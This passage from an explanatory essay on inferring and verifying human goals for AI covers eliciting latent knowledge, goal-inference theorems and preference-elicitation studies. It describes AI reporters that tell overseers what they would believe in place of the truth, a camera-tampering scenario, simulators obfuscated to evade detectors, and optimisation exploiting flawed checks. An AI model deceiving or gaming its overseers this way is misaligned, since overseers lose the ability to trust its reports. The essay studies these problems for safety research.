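Cannell wanted to fit a model to an enormous record of human behaviour, with one part representing what people believe about the world and another representing what they want. Engineers could then move the second part into a machine that was better at planning. Christiano agreed that the model would predict human behaviour very well, but he saw no reason why training would make each part represent what its label said. People plan imperfectly, so a sensible utility function combined with perfect planning predicts them badly. Training improves the predictions by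 encoding the details of human error in whichever part of the model they fit. In Christiano's extreme case, the "utility function" gives 1 point whenever the person does what the model predicts.

The kitchen example shows why the data can favour such a function. Suppose the person makes coffee on seven mornings out of ten and tea on the other three, when she has slept badly and picks up the wrong tin. If she is a coffee lover who follows the Boltzmann model from earlier, with a 73 per cent chance of coffee each morning, the probability of that exact sequence is

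0.73⁷ × 0.27³ ≈ 0.002.

A component that rewards her for doing whatever an accurate predictor expects can raise the probability almost to 1, so it explains the record about 460 times better. But a planner given this component would learn only to repeat her habits, including choosing the wrong tins.

After writing out the equations, Cannell accepted that the two parts could substitute for each other. He proposed training the part for beliefs first, on data in which nobody acts, and limiting its size to roughly that of the human cortex. Christiano thought a working version would need an increasingly detailed model of the brain, and said he had never heard a contemporary cognitive scientist endorse anything suitable. Cannell later agreed that fully pursuing the approach seems to require reverse engineering the brain.

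Cannell set aside the question of how anyone would know they had found a person's true utility function. He added that the most important situations to test are hypothetical future ones, which nobody can test.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Similar problems arise with facts that are much less controversial than values. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose video looks best. Some sequences would tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe after a thief has taken it. To predict that video, the system must in some sense know about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the system to tell people what it knows about things they can't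 see.

The obvious method is to add a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. Developers would train it on simple scenarios in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. Two very different reporters would get perfect scores:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
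- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple scenarios, people reach the right conclusion and both reporters give the same answers. When a thief fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible way it could fail. They don't claim that training would produce the simulator.

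Grading mistakes make training more likely to produce the simulator. If a grader marks one true answer as false, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all the marks, but the rule "say what the questioner believes" still does. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* calls this a particularly nasty way for training to go wrong when the machine knows more than the grader. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* raises the same concern about any model that learns from questions and answers written by people.

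In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would make significant progress towards a solution or understand why the problem was hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) partly explain the difficulty with a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the training environment as a causal diagram showing what the machine and its developers can each observe. A variable is latent for the developers if they can't observe it directly.

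One example is a system that answers questions about the weather. The system and its developers receive the same reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check an answer about temperature against these reports. They can't check an answer about sunshine this way because nobody measured it, even though the system may be able to infer it from the other readings.

The theorem concerns training strategies that do not favour one "robustly capable" agent over another. A robustly capable agent would perform optimally however conditions changed. Friedl and colleagues prove that any such strategy may fail to produce an honest agent and instead produce one that simulates the evaluation, even if every evaluation during training is correct. Therefore, no strategy that depends only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty. The result also applies to systems that only answer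 questions and never act.

Friedl and colleagues also show that correct feedback can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly under certain conditions. Their theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest agent, but it doesn't give the probability of a dishonest one. It also doesn't rule out strategies that examine how the agent works internally.

Some latent variables become observable with better instruments. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. If Taylor is right about the brain, neuroscience might one day make terminal goals observable too, but nobody has an instrument that can do this yet.

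Goals are also harder to elicit than facts about a vault. In the simple vault scenarios, people can be certain that the diamond is on its pedestal. They may be unsure whether someone drinks coffee for the taste or the caffeine, even when nothing is hidden from them. However, Christiano and colleagues think that honest answers to quite narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function, even for a very powerful system. If so, developers who solved ELK might not need a list of terminal goals.

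### Predicting choices

Without the true list of a person's goals, developers have to check the inferred list against something else, and the most plentiful substitute is her behaviour. They could hide some of her choices from the machine and score its list on how well it predicts them. This would quickly expose a list that wrongly includes waking the baby among her goals.

A goal list predicts a person's choices only when combined with a model of how that person chooses, so testing the predictions tests the list and the model together. A false list can do well if the model treats the choices that don't fit it as mistakes, and a true one can do badly if the model assumes that the person never makes mistakes. Even with a good model, several lists may predict the same choices. This is a problem of identifiability, and more data of the same kind may not solve it.

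### Asking people to approve the list

Developers could instead show the list to people and reward the machine when they approve. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a form of reward modelling in which people answer many questions about what they want. Errors can come from these answers as well as from the machine learning, because people have limited knowledge and various biases. The quality of their answers also probably depends on how the questions are asked.

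An invented example shows how much a small bias can matter. A machine has recorded 100 choices that the person from the kitchen made at work, and it produces two candidate lists of her goals. They differ in one line. The true list includes her wish for her colleagues to admire her, which the false list replaces with a wish for them to do well.

In 98 cases, both lists lead to the same choice, because helping a colleague also wins admiration. In the other two, she could point out a colleague's mistake privately or in front of their manager. She did it in front of the manager, as someone with the true list of goals would, whereas someone with the false list would do it privately.

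Graders, who may include the woman herself, then choose what they think she would really want in each case. They are right in the 98 easy cases. In the other two, they choose the private conversation, which is closer to how she would like to see herself.

| Signal (invented example) | Score of the true list | Score of the false list |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the graders | 98 | 100 |
| Agreement with her choices | 100 | 98 |

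A developer who trains on the graders' answers will get the false list. The 98 cases that the graders got right make no difference, because both lists score the same on them. More data of the same kind would only make the result more certain, because with 1,000 cases the false list would lead by 20 points instead of 2.

Random errors would do much less harm. If the graders had no bias but misjudged one hard case in five, 20 hard cases would favour the true list by about 16 to 4. Collecting more answers reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't correct a bias.

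In this example, the woman's choices favour the true list, but the developer cannot know that they are the better guide. She may have corrected her colleagues in public because she wants admiration, or she may have been tired and regretted it later, in which case the human model should count both choices as mistakes. To tell which explanation is right, the developer would have to know what she wants.

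### Agents whose goals are known

Developers know the goals of agents they have programmed, so they could create thousands of artificial agents, train a machine to infer goals from the agents' behaviour, and score every answer exactly. Once the machine was reliable, they would apply it to people. AssistanceZero learned to predict building plans in a similar way.

This signal rewards a machine for correctly inferring the goals of agents like those in the training set, and people may be different. For example, a man may smoke but say he wants to quit. If 90 per cent of the artificial agents that behave like him want to smoke and complain about it anyway, while 10 per cent have an addiction they would like to lose, a well-trained machine will assign a 90 per cent probability to his wanting to smoke. If the developers reverse these proportions, it will assign a 90 per cent probability to his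 wanting to quit.

Each machine could get the best possible score on its own test agents. The scores don't show which set of agents the man resembles, so the developers' choice of training data partly decides the answer. He may not closely resemble either set. He might want to avoid both the cravings and the damage to his health, and a sufficiently capable helper would look for a way to remove the cravings.

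These tests are better at exposing bad methods than at proving that a method works on people. A machine that can't recover the goals of simple programs is unlikely to do better with humans. Developers can make the tests harder by leaving whole types of agent out of the training set. They can also test the machine on people they have given a goal, as in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase.

### A driving test for values

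Test questions can make better use of a person's judgement than a random sample of her choices. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tried to design a kind of driving test that a person could give to any robot. They note that CIRL and related methods aim to align a robot's values with a person's but provide no way to check whether they have succeeded.

In their definition, a robot is ε-value aligned if, for every state s,

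V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε.

V*(s) is the highest expected reward that any policy could collect starting from state s, and V(s) is the expected reward for the robot's policy from the same state. Both use the human's reward function, which Brown and colleagues treat as correct. Alignment is exact when ε is 0.

Most of their tests also assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always chooses what is best by its own reward function, and that this function and the human's are weighted sums of the same features. Under these assumptions, each question can rule out a whole range of weights.

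For example, suppose the features in a kitchen are cups of coffee and times the baby wakes. The person's weights are +2 for a cup and −10 for a waking. The test has two questions:

- If there is instant coffee, which makes no noise, would the robot make a cup or do nothing?
- If there are only beans, and the grinder is certain to wake the baby, would the robot grind them or do nothing?

A robot with weights of +1 for coffee and −1.5 for waking the baby makes the instant coffee, and it leaves the grinder alone because 1 − 1.5 is negative. In this kitchen it will always choose as she would, even though it gives much less weight to waking the baby than she does. But in a kitchen where the grinder wakes the baby only 30 per cent of the time, their choices would differ. By her weights, grinding is worth 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1, so she would go without coffee. By the robot's weights, it is worth 1 −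 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.55, so the robot would grind the beans.

Brown and colleagues prove that a more powerful test, using only two specially designed environments, can check a rational robot for every environment with the same states and the same human reward function. The actions, transition probabilities and discount factor can differ, and the reward function doesn't have to be a weighted sum of known features.

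That two queries are enough is less surprising given how much the tester can do. Brown and colleagues call the tester "omnipotent" because it can construct any environment and read the robot's complete policy in it. If there are 1,000 states, one query reveals what the robot would do in all of them. Earlier researchers had shown that the number of such queries needed to learn another agent's reward function grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Verification needs fewer because the tester already has the correct reward function and only has to check whether the robot's choices are good enough by it.

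A tester who sees only individual actions can't verify exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state. For example, a robot that makes a bad choice 1 per cent of the time would pass a ten-question test about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰).

Brown and colleagues also built tests for people who can't write down their reward function. In a driving simulator, a program asked a simulated person to compare pairs of routes, inferred her preferences, and turned them into a test. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's answers was 72 per cent accurate. A test with that accuracy provides useful evidence about a robot but is a weak basis for giving it much power.

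Every version of the test depends on a human who can supply the right answers. In the two-environment theorem, the tester has the complete reward function, but with real people the program has to infer it from their answers, so any bias in those answers ends up in the test. If the woman in the invented example said she would rather correct her colleagues privately, the false list would pass the test and the true one would fail.

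Another version asks the robot directly for its weights. This takes only one query, but it assumes that the robot reports them accurately, which is what developers are trying to achieve through elicitation. The method is still helpful when a person can make particular comparisons but can't state the general rule behind them. She may be sure that the baby's sleep matters more than a cup of coffee without being able to list everything she wants.

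### Looking inside the machine

If we can't tell an honest report from a convincing one by its content, we might be able to by examining the calculations that produced it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes several proposals for detecting a reporter that simulates a human by looking at how it works. One trains a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, since that activity should contain useful information about what people do if the reporter is simulating a person. Another measures how much the reporter has to change before it predicts people well, and a third looks for structural similarities between the reporter and a known predictor of human behaviour.

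These methods need to distinguish a reporter that predicts what people would say from one that answers correctly, since both give the same answers whenever people are right. The Alignment Research Center suggests using questions on which people are uncertain, or testing whether the reporter's activity predicts how uncertain people say they are. It also gives a counterexample in which a deliberately obfuscated human simulator still works out what people believe, but in a form that the detector can't recognise.

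The counterexample shows that inspection can fail, but not that it usually will. The risk is greater if developers train the reporter to score well on the detector, because this favours any simulator the detector misses. Using the detector only to examine the finished reporter avoids that selection pressure.

To verify a list of goals, inspection would have to show both that the machine reports what it has inferred and that it has inferred the right goals. A machine that reports its inferences accurately can still be wrong about people. Its internal workings might show that it does model the smoker as someone who wants to smoke, but not whether he actually wants to.

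### How much the argument proves

The missing-feedback argument can support three conclusions of different strength: no signal is perfect, no signal is useful, or no signal remains useful under strong optimisation.

There is a good case that no known signal is perfect. Each signal described above can rank a false list higher than the true one, and the theorem by Friedl and colleagues shows that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest report. But this doesn't prove that a perfect signal is impossible, since better brain measurements or inspection methods might provide one.

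The argument leaves room for imperfect but useful checks, and the evidence suggests that they exist. Testing against held-out choices reveals many false lists, testing on artificial agents reveals bad methods, and even the pilot test with real people was right more often than not. Combining imperfect tests can also make them more reliable. If two independent tests each let through 20 per cent of false lists, only 4 per cent will pass both. The improvement is smaller if the tests share a weakness, such as relying on the same person's flattering view of herself.

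Optimisation makes the same signal less reliable, because a wider search finds more of its mistakes. Suppose a test always passes the true list and also passes 1 per cent of false ones. If developers test the true list alongside ten false ones, they should expect 0.1 false lists to pass, but with a million false ones they should expect 10,000. Training a large neural network searches very many possibilities, so a signal that works well for checking a few lists may work poorly for training.

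Keeping a test out of training helps only while developers don't search against it in some other way. If they retrain the machine whenever it fails, and each attempt produces a new false list with a 1 per cent chance of passing, there is a 63 per cent chance that one will pass within 100 attempts. Developers therefore have good reason to distrust known signals under strong optimisation, but this doesn't prove that every signal would fail. A signal could still be reliable if its mistakes were rare enough, or too hard for the search to find.

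Taylor doesn't apply the argument to every system. In the discussion of her essay, she wrote that she saw little alignment problem with language models, because they approximate human agency and rely on human concepts. Human evaluation of these models seemed sufficient to her, given enough thought and help from other language models. One commenter argued that models trained on more than a trillion tokens of human text already understand those concepts very well.

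Taylor was more worried about later systems that might develop better concepts of their own. A human goal such as having good relationships might then have no obvious counterpart in the machine's model of the world. Someone would have to translate the goal before the machine could pursue it, and would need a way to check the translation.

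## The case that human judgements are check enough

People can often recognise what they value even when they can't define it. The woman in the kitchen couldn't write out her terminal goals, but she would know at once that a robot had done wrong by waking the baby. Optimists think that a large record of such judgements is the feedback signal Taylor believes is missing. They would train a machine to predict the judgements, test it on judgements it hasn't seen, and accept that it will be about as reliable as the people who made the judgements. One commenter replied to Taylor that people can simply tell a great deal about human values, and asked how else children could learn them.

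### Concepts that a language model already has

A commenter on Taylor's essay applied a lesson from machine learning to values. When something is hard to specify, engineers can often train a system on a different task that requires it, then specialise the system. A model that predicts human writing has to predict what people praise, resent and forgive, so it needs something like the concepts of kindness and betrayal. Developers then only have to pick out the right concept rather than build it from feedback.

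Picking out a concept takes much less information than defining it. If a model had a million candidates for "what people would want here", 20 well-chosen yes-or-no judgements could single out one of them, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. This works only if the right concept is among the million and all 20 judgements are correct. If the judges shared a bias, their answers would lead to a wrong concept just as quickly.

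Another commenter thought reinforcement learning from human feedback was already doing this reasonably well. Chatbots seemed to follow the values people express in writing, even in cases that were almost certainly not in their training data, and when they erred, they were usually too cautious. This commenter expected difficulty only with values so alien that nobody had written about them.

### A value function that people can question

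Matthew Barnett applied this optimism to goal specifications in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He is interested in an explicit function that people can use to evaluate any outcome, which is more useful than a machine's undisclosed understanding of human values. He argues that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected it to be hard both to build such a function and to give a machine the goal of maximising it.

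Barnett's main example comes from an essay by Yudkowsky in which a man asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. GPT-4, then a leading language model, rarely made mistakes of this kind. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate value function. By "adequate" he meant about as good as an ordinary person's judgement, and he offered to bet against anyone who thought models would fall short of that.

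If Barnett is right, a goal specification could be a language model instead of a list. A second machine would query the model, and people could check it by giving it cases to judge. He claims only that people can use GPT-4 to find out which outcomes are good, not that it cares about human values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that training can correct a machine's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing in the world corrects its wrong preferences. The complexity of human wishes matters to him because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, which he considers much harder than getting it into its predictions.

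Others in the discussion asked whether a designer might only need a line of code that queries a language model about what is good. A critic answered that a program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picked up, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Barnett's defenders found the comparison unfair because a stranger would know nothing about the decision, couldn't absorb all the relevant facts and would think more slowly than the machine. A language model built into the machine would have access to its knowledge and could follow its reasoning.

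These differences give the language model more information to draw on, but its judgements can still be wrong. As another commenter objected, its answers about values are still a proxy, because developers trained it to give answers that people rate highly. The problem of specifying values now arises in training. A planner that searched for whatever outcome the model rated highest would also find outcomes that the model rated too highly by mistake. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger when people consult the model about ordinary proposals than when a powerful machine maximises the model's ratings.

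Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting and preferring is also hard to apply to actual models. One commenter asked how anyone could know that a language model merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Another, Vojta Kovarik, would say that current models care about people's preferences, but not that they care robustly. He wanted to know whether a model would also come to care about other things, whether its concern would carry over correctly to new situations, and whether it would survive much stronger optimisation. He would have been more optimistic if users couldn't talk models out of their rules, even without extra filters.

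### Turning choices into a written list

Experiments can test part of the optimists' claim, that a record of judgements is enough to produce a useful written list. Developers sometimes give a language model a constitution, which is a list of principles in plain language, and have it judge answers by those principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process. They started from records of which of two answers people preferred and looked for the short list that would best help a language model reconstruct the choices. Their method has four main stages:

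1. A language model sees a pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as irrelevant.
4. The program discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the best few, usually five.

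The score is the percentage of pairs on which a model using the list makes the same choice as the person. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Choices to reconstruct | Model without a list | Model with the inferred list |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers preferred | 100% | 92% |
| The same choices reversed | 0% | 84% |
| People's choices between chatbot answers | 73% | 68% |
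| The same choices reversed | 27% | 66% |

For the top three rows, Findeis and colleagues generated the choices from known principles and scored each list on the same 30 pairs that had produced it. The other two rows use AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. The lists for these rows came from 65 pairs and were scored on 65 others.

The 73 per cent supports Barnett, since the model could already predict many human preferences without a list. The 68 per cent is therefore weak evidence for the list, which made the model slightly worse. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model gave too much weight to a few principles and too little to subtler considerations. The reversed choices are better evidence that a list can carry information, because the model would not have made them without one. A small reward model that they trained further on the same data scored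 69 per cent on the ordinary choices, so a readable list did about as well with this little data. They expect that a reward model with much more data might do better.

The recorded choices were essential for selecting good principles. When the researchers skipped the testing and filtering and picked principles at random, agreement fell from 87 to 52 per cent for the arbitrary tastes and from 66 to 41 per cent for the reversed AlpacaEval choices. This is good evidence that human judgements can separate better lists from worse ones, though they can't certify a list of terminal goals.

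Some inferred principles are ones that few people would endorse. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, the principle of choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97 per cent of the pairs and matched 57 per cent of those choices. Three of the six lists from the ordinary AlpacaEval choices also favoured verbose or redundant answers. A reader can cross out such a principle, but the list would probably score lower without it, because it helps to predict what people chose. To justify the edit, she has to trust her own view of what she wants over the record of her choices.

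### Letting the machine ask

A machine can also question people instead of waiting for them to choose. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict each person's judgements about new cases. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences or labelled example articles. The study had 388 participants.

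The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the answer the person later chose. Interviews did better than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Interviews with yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, although the study was too small to rule out chance for the moral questions. Participants generally found interviews no more demanding than writing. They disagreed about as much as if they had split 77 to 23 on every question, so GPT-4 couldn't have done well by assuming everyone wanted the same thing.

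Some people's written paragraphs predicted their own judgements poorly. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People also overestimated how much they had covered. Those who described their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the moral questions, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. This supports the optimists' preference for judgements about cases over statements of rules. It also means a person's approval of a list is weak evidence until she has seen what the list implies.

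Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed what people wanted. The judgements of people interviewed by GPT-4 looked much like those of people who had written paragraphs. This is reassuring for a five-minute interview with a model that nobody had trained to influence answers, but a system that developers reward for accurate predictions would have a stronger incentive to influence them.

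Later researchers have tested similar methods on more people. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a study in which 960 participants each spent about seven and a half minutes answering a program's questions about food or images. Half played an assigned character and half followed their own tastes. Improvements that the researchers had found with simulated users also appeared with real ones.

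*From Weights to Words* (2026) combines choices with corrections. After each choice between two options, the person sees plain statements of what the model would infer from it, and she can affirm or edit them. If she chose coffee and read "you like the taste of coffee", she could change it to "I need the caffeine". The model then looks for the preferences θ that minimise

misfit to her choices + penalty for large values of θ + penalty for departing from her corrections.

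A person's corrections influence the result but don't determine it, and enough choices that contradict them can outweigh them. This suits someone who is sometimes wrong about herself, but designers still have to decide how much weight to give what she says relative to what she does.

### What the scores measure

All of these scores measure agreement with people's judgements. For instance, *PRISM-X* (2026) describes an experiment that brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers in an earlier study. They talked to and ranked four models, including one that researchers had tuned to the participants' own earlier ratings. This test is more realistic than predicting labels, but it still measures which model people like.

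People's judgements can differ from their goals because people misreport or don't know what they want. Findeis and colleagues warn that their method can't show whether the people who made the choices used any of the inferred principles, and that quite different lists of principles may explain the same choices. The score also depends on the model that reads the list. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) points out that this model determines which principles matter, how to resolve conflicts between them and how to handle vague ones.

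For some data, no list can score highly. When the four AlpacaEval labellers split evenly, the researchers picked the "right" answer at random, and no account of human values can predict a random choice. A score of 68 per cent may therefore be closer to the best possible than it looks.

A more serious limit is that the scores mainly cover common situations. The ranking rule in *Inverse Constitutional AI* shows how rare ones can disappear. In every 100 Chatbot Arena pairs, the principle favouring overly long answers gains about

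97 × (0.57 − 0.43) ≈ 14 votes.

Suppose another principle forbids helping with poisonings, applies to 5 pairs in 100 and is always right. It gains only 5 votes, and the program would discard it anyway because it applies to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs. Designers could lower the threshold or give extra weight to important cases, but to do so they would have to know which cases matter most to people, which is part of what they want to learn from the list.

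### Approval and considered judgement

Taylor objects that even if a machine could predict people's judgements perfectly, serving those judgements would mean optimising for human approval, which isn't what people want as agents. In the earlier example of the two lists, a machine that served the woman's stated values would help her colleagues do well and leave her without the admiration she had been working for. Taylor thinks people would have a motive to stop such a machine from controlling the future. In her view, children learn what they are supposed to say about values, but they also have built-in aims that these lessons don't replace.

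Her critics doubt that the built-in aims are a truer set of values. One argues that upbringing shapes what the brain aims for as well as what people say. Another argues that Jains, whose religion forbids harming living things, and the Mongols of Genghis Khan's time seem to differ too much for values to be mostly inborn. A third thinks that values are mostly concepts people form and share through language, and that they don't naturally take the form of a utility function. On this view, human writing is the right place to look for them.

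The man who smokes but says he wants to quit is a hard case for Taylor's definition. His craving is a motive in his brain and hard to fake, so by her standard it plausibly counts as one of his values. But if he asked a machine for help, he would presumably want it to act on his decision to quit. The critics think a person's values may just be the judgements she would stand by after thinking them over, in which case she has no hidden list of values that she could be wrong about.

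This is a good reply to Taylor, but it defends considered judgements, and most of the data consists of quick ones. Someone who clicks on the longer of two answers hasn't decided that she values length. People also change their standards. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that users of tools for writing criteria to judge language models revise those criteria once they inspect the outputs. A record of someone's judgements may therefore misrepresent what she would say after seeing more examples.

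The debate about Barnett's essay depended on the same ambiguity. One reader noticed that Barnett used "human values" to mean roughly what people say when asked, while his opponents meant what people would conclude after long moral deliberation with new ideas and arguments. Yudkowsky calls a version of this ideal "coherent extrapolated volition". The reader thought GPT-4 could supply the ordinary answers but not the results of such deliberation, and wasn't sure the ideal made sense. If it does, today's judgements are only evidence about it, but otherwise considered judgements may be the best standard anyone can have.

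*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values. They rely on "preferences" instead, which risks reducing complicated ideals to choices between two options.

### Following instructions instead

Barnett also argued that a machine with a limited task doesn't need to know all of human values. To cure cancer safely, it needs to know enough to avoid killing the patients or causing other serious harm. Some of Taylor's critics would therefore build a machine that follows instructions, works out what the user meant, and checks with her when a decision is important or her meaning is unclear. If its plan for curing cancer were to eliminate the human population painlessly, it would tell the user, she would object, and it would look for another plan.

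This removes a large part of the checking problem. Nobody has to write or verify a complete list of terminal goals, or decide how to combine the lists of people who disagree. The machine only has to model what one person wants now, which is easier than modelling what everyone would want in the long run. Its mistakes are also easier to notice because, as in Taylor's example of washing dishes, a person who has given an instruction can usually tell whether she got what she asked for, and her complaints give the machine feedback.

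An instruction still leaves a great deal unsaid. One commenter suggests that a machine could fill the gaps with its knowledge of how the world normally looks when someone has carried out the instruction. For "fill the cup", it would aim for likely worlds according to

P(world | the cup is full) ∝ P(the cup is full | world) × P(world).

A full cup in an ordinary kitchen is far more probable than a full cup at the centre of an enormous machine built to keep it full, so the system would leave the rest of the world alone. The rule works well for cups but gives less guidance on curing cancer, because there is no normal world in which someone has already cured it.

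The rest of the checking has to be done for each instruction. Arbital divides safe planning into recognising when the job is done, finding a way to do it without bad side effects, and letting the user verify the plan through further questions. The machine has to know which side effects the user would consider bad and when to ask her, and it can't ask about a concern it doesn't know she has.

Suppose a machine misunderstands 20 instructions in 1,000, asks the user about 18 of them, and carries out the other two wrongly. If the user notices, she can correct the machine, and the developers can train on her complaint. But if the harm is somewhere she can't see, she will report that she is satisfied, and training will reward the machine for its mistake.

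Yudkowsky would also like a machine to accept correction and limit its impact on the world, but he doubts that language models can learn these aims from human writing, because the aims are not everyday human values. A commenter replied that people do write about them, for example when they discuss doing what someone says. A language model can probably learn the concepts this way. As with human values in general, learning the concepts doesn't settle whether the model will act on them.

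The robot in the off-switch game asks only because it expects to learn something, but an instruction-following machine can ask because someone has told it to, so it can keep asking even as it grows more confident. But the user can judge a plan only as well as she understands it. She can judge a plan for making coffee from one sentence, but a plan for curing cancer might have thousands of steps, and she would have to rely on the machine's summary. To know that the summary was honest and complete, she would need a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, at least for the parts of the plan she couldn't check herself.

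## Whether behaviour determines the goals behind it

If two people with different goals would act alike in every possible situation, no amount of observation could show which goal each of them has. More data and better machines would make their behaviour easier to predict, but a machine would still need some assumption about how people think to choose between the two goals.

### The easy goal inference problem

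Christiano isolates this difficulty by imagining a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because a real machine would have much less to work with, but he considers it far from solved.

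A machine that only had to imitate her could use the table as it is. To do better than she does, it has to know which entries are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. Making the model of her more accurate, which is how engineers normally improve a model, wouldn't help, because a perfectly accurate model picks up the wrong tin exactly as often as she does. The machine could work out what to do differently only from a model of her errors, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

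Christiano doubts that a description of human errors would be any easier to write than a complete description of human behaviour. People's decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, rather than from rational choice with some noise added. If scientists found a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, Christiano thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what people want a machine to pursue for them. They might also conclude that the question was not well defined.

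### Cake seven times in ten

A small example shows what the data leave open. Someone chooses between cake and salad at lunch, and over thousands of lunches she picks cake 7 times in 10. Under the Boltzmann model,

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the value of cake to her minus the value of salad. Her choices therefore fix the product

β × gap = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

More lunches would make the 0.85 more precise, but they would never separate β from the gap. These three explanations all predict cake 70 per cent of the time:

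| Explanation | β | Gap in favour of cake |
|---|---|---|
| A weak preference for cake, followed fairly reliably | 10 | 0.085 |
| A strong preference for cake, followed erratically | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| A preference for salad, systematically thwarted | −1 | −0.85 |

Being unable to tell a weak preference from a strong one is often harmless. If β is the same for all her choices, the machine can multiply every value by 100 without changing which option is best for her. But people may choose lunch carelessly and a flat carefully, and then the machine can't compare how strongly they feel about each. It also can't decide who should get the last slice when two people each pick cake 7 times in 10.

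A negative β, which means that a person systematically acts against their own goals, is more serious because it reverses what a helpful machine should do. It would be strange for someone to do this in everything, but people do sometimes intend to eat salad and then eat cake whenever it is on the counter.

Shah gave a similar example in his AXRP interview, saying that a machine shouldn't conclude that someone doesn't care about living a long time just because she eats a slice of cake. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that the machine would also see her put on a seatbelt. Shah replied that a machine that assumed she was perfectly rational could reconcile the two by concluding that she minds dying in a car crash but doesn't mind dying of whatever cake causes. It could explain any mistake as intentional by adding distinctions like this one.

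### Any goal fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the problem isn't specific to the Boltzmann model. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all her rationality and biases and turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains her behaviour if p(R) is the policy she follows. They assume the machine already knows this policy perfectly.

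Their theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the person's actual policy. Her behaviour therefore cannot rule out any goal unless the machine assumes something about her planner.

Several of the explanations that survive are absurd:

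| Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores goals and returns her actual policy | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | Copy her |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | Avoid doing what she does |
| Her true planner, adjusted to pursue the opposite of its input | The negative of her true reward | The worst it can by her standards |

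The machine that copies her has the "utility function" that Christiano described to Cannell. Mindermann and Armstrong also use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some goal that fits the evidence is at least half the greatest loss any policy could cause under any goal.

Watching a person in more environments doesn't necessarily help identify her goals. If she were perfectly rational, a sufficiently varied set of environments would reveal her reward function, apart from harmless changes of scale. But if her planner could be anything, it might fail in a different way in each new environment.

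### Why simplicity does not help

Absurd explanations fit the data in every science. For example, the evidence so far is compatible with an invisible god who will turn off the sun tomorrow, but scientists reject this idea because simpler explanations fit equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that when inferring goals from behaviour, a preference for simple explanations favours the absurd planners. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

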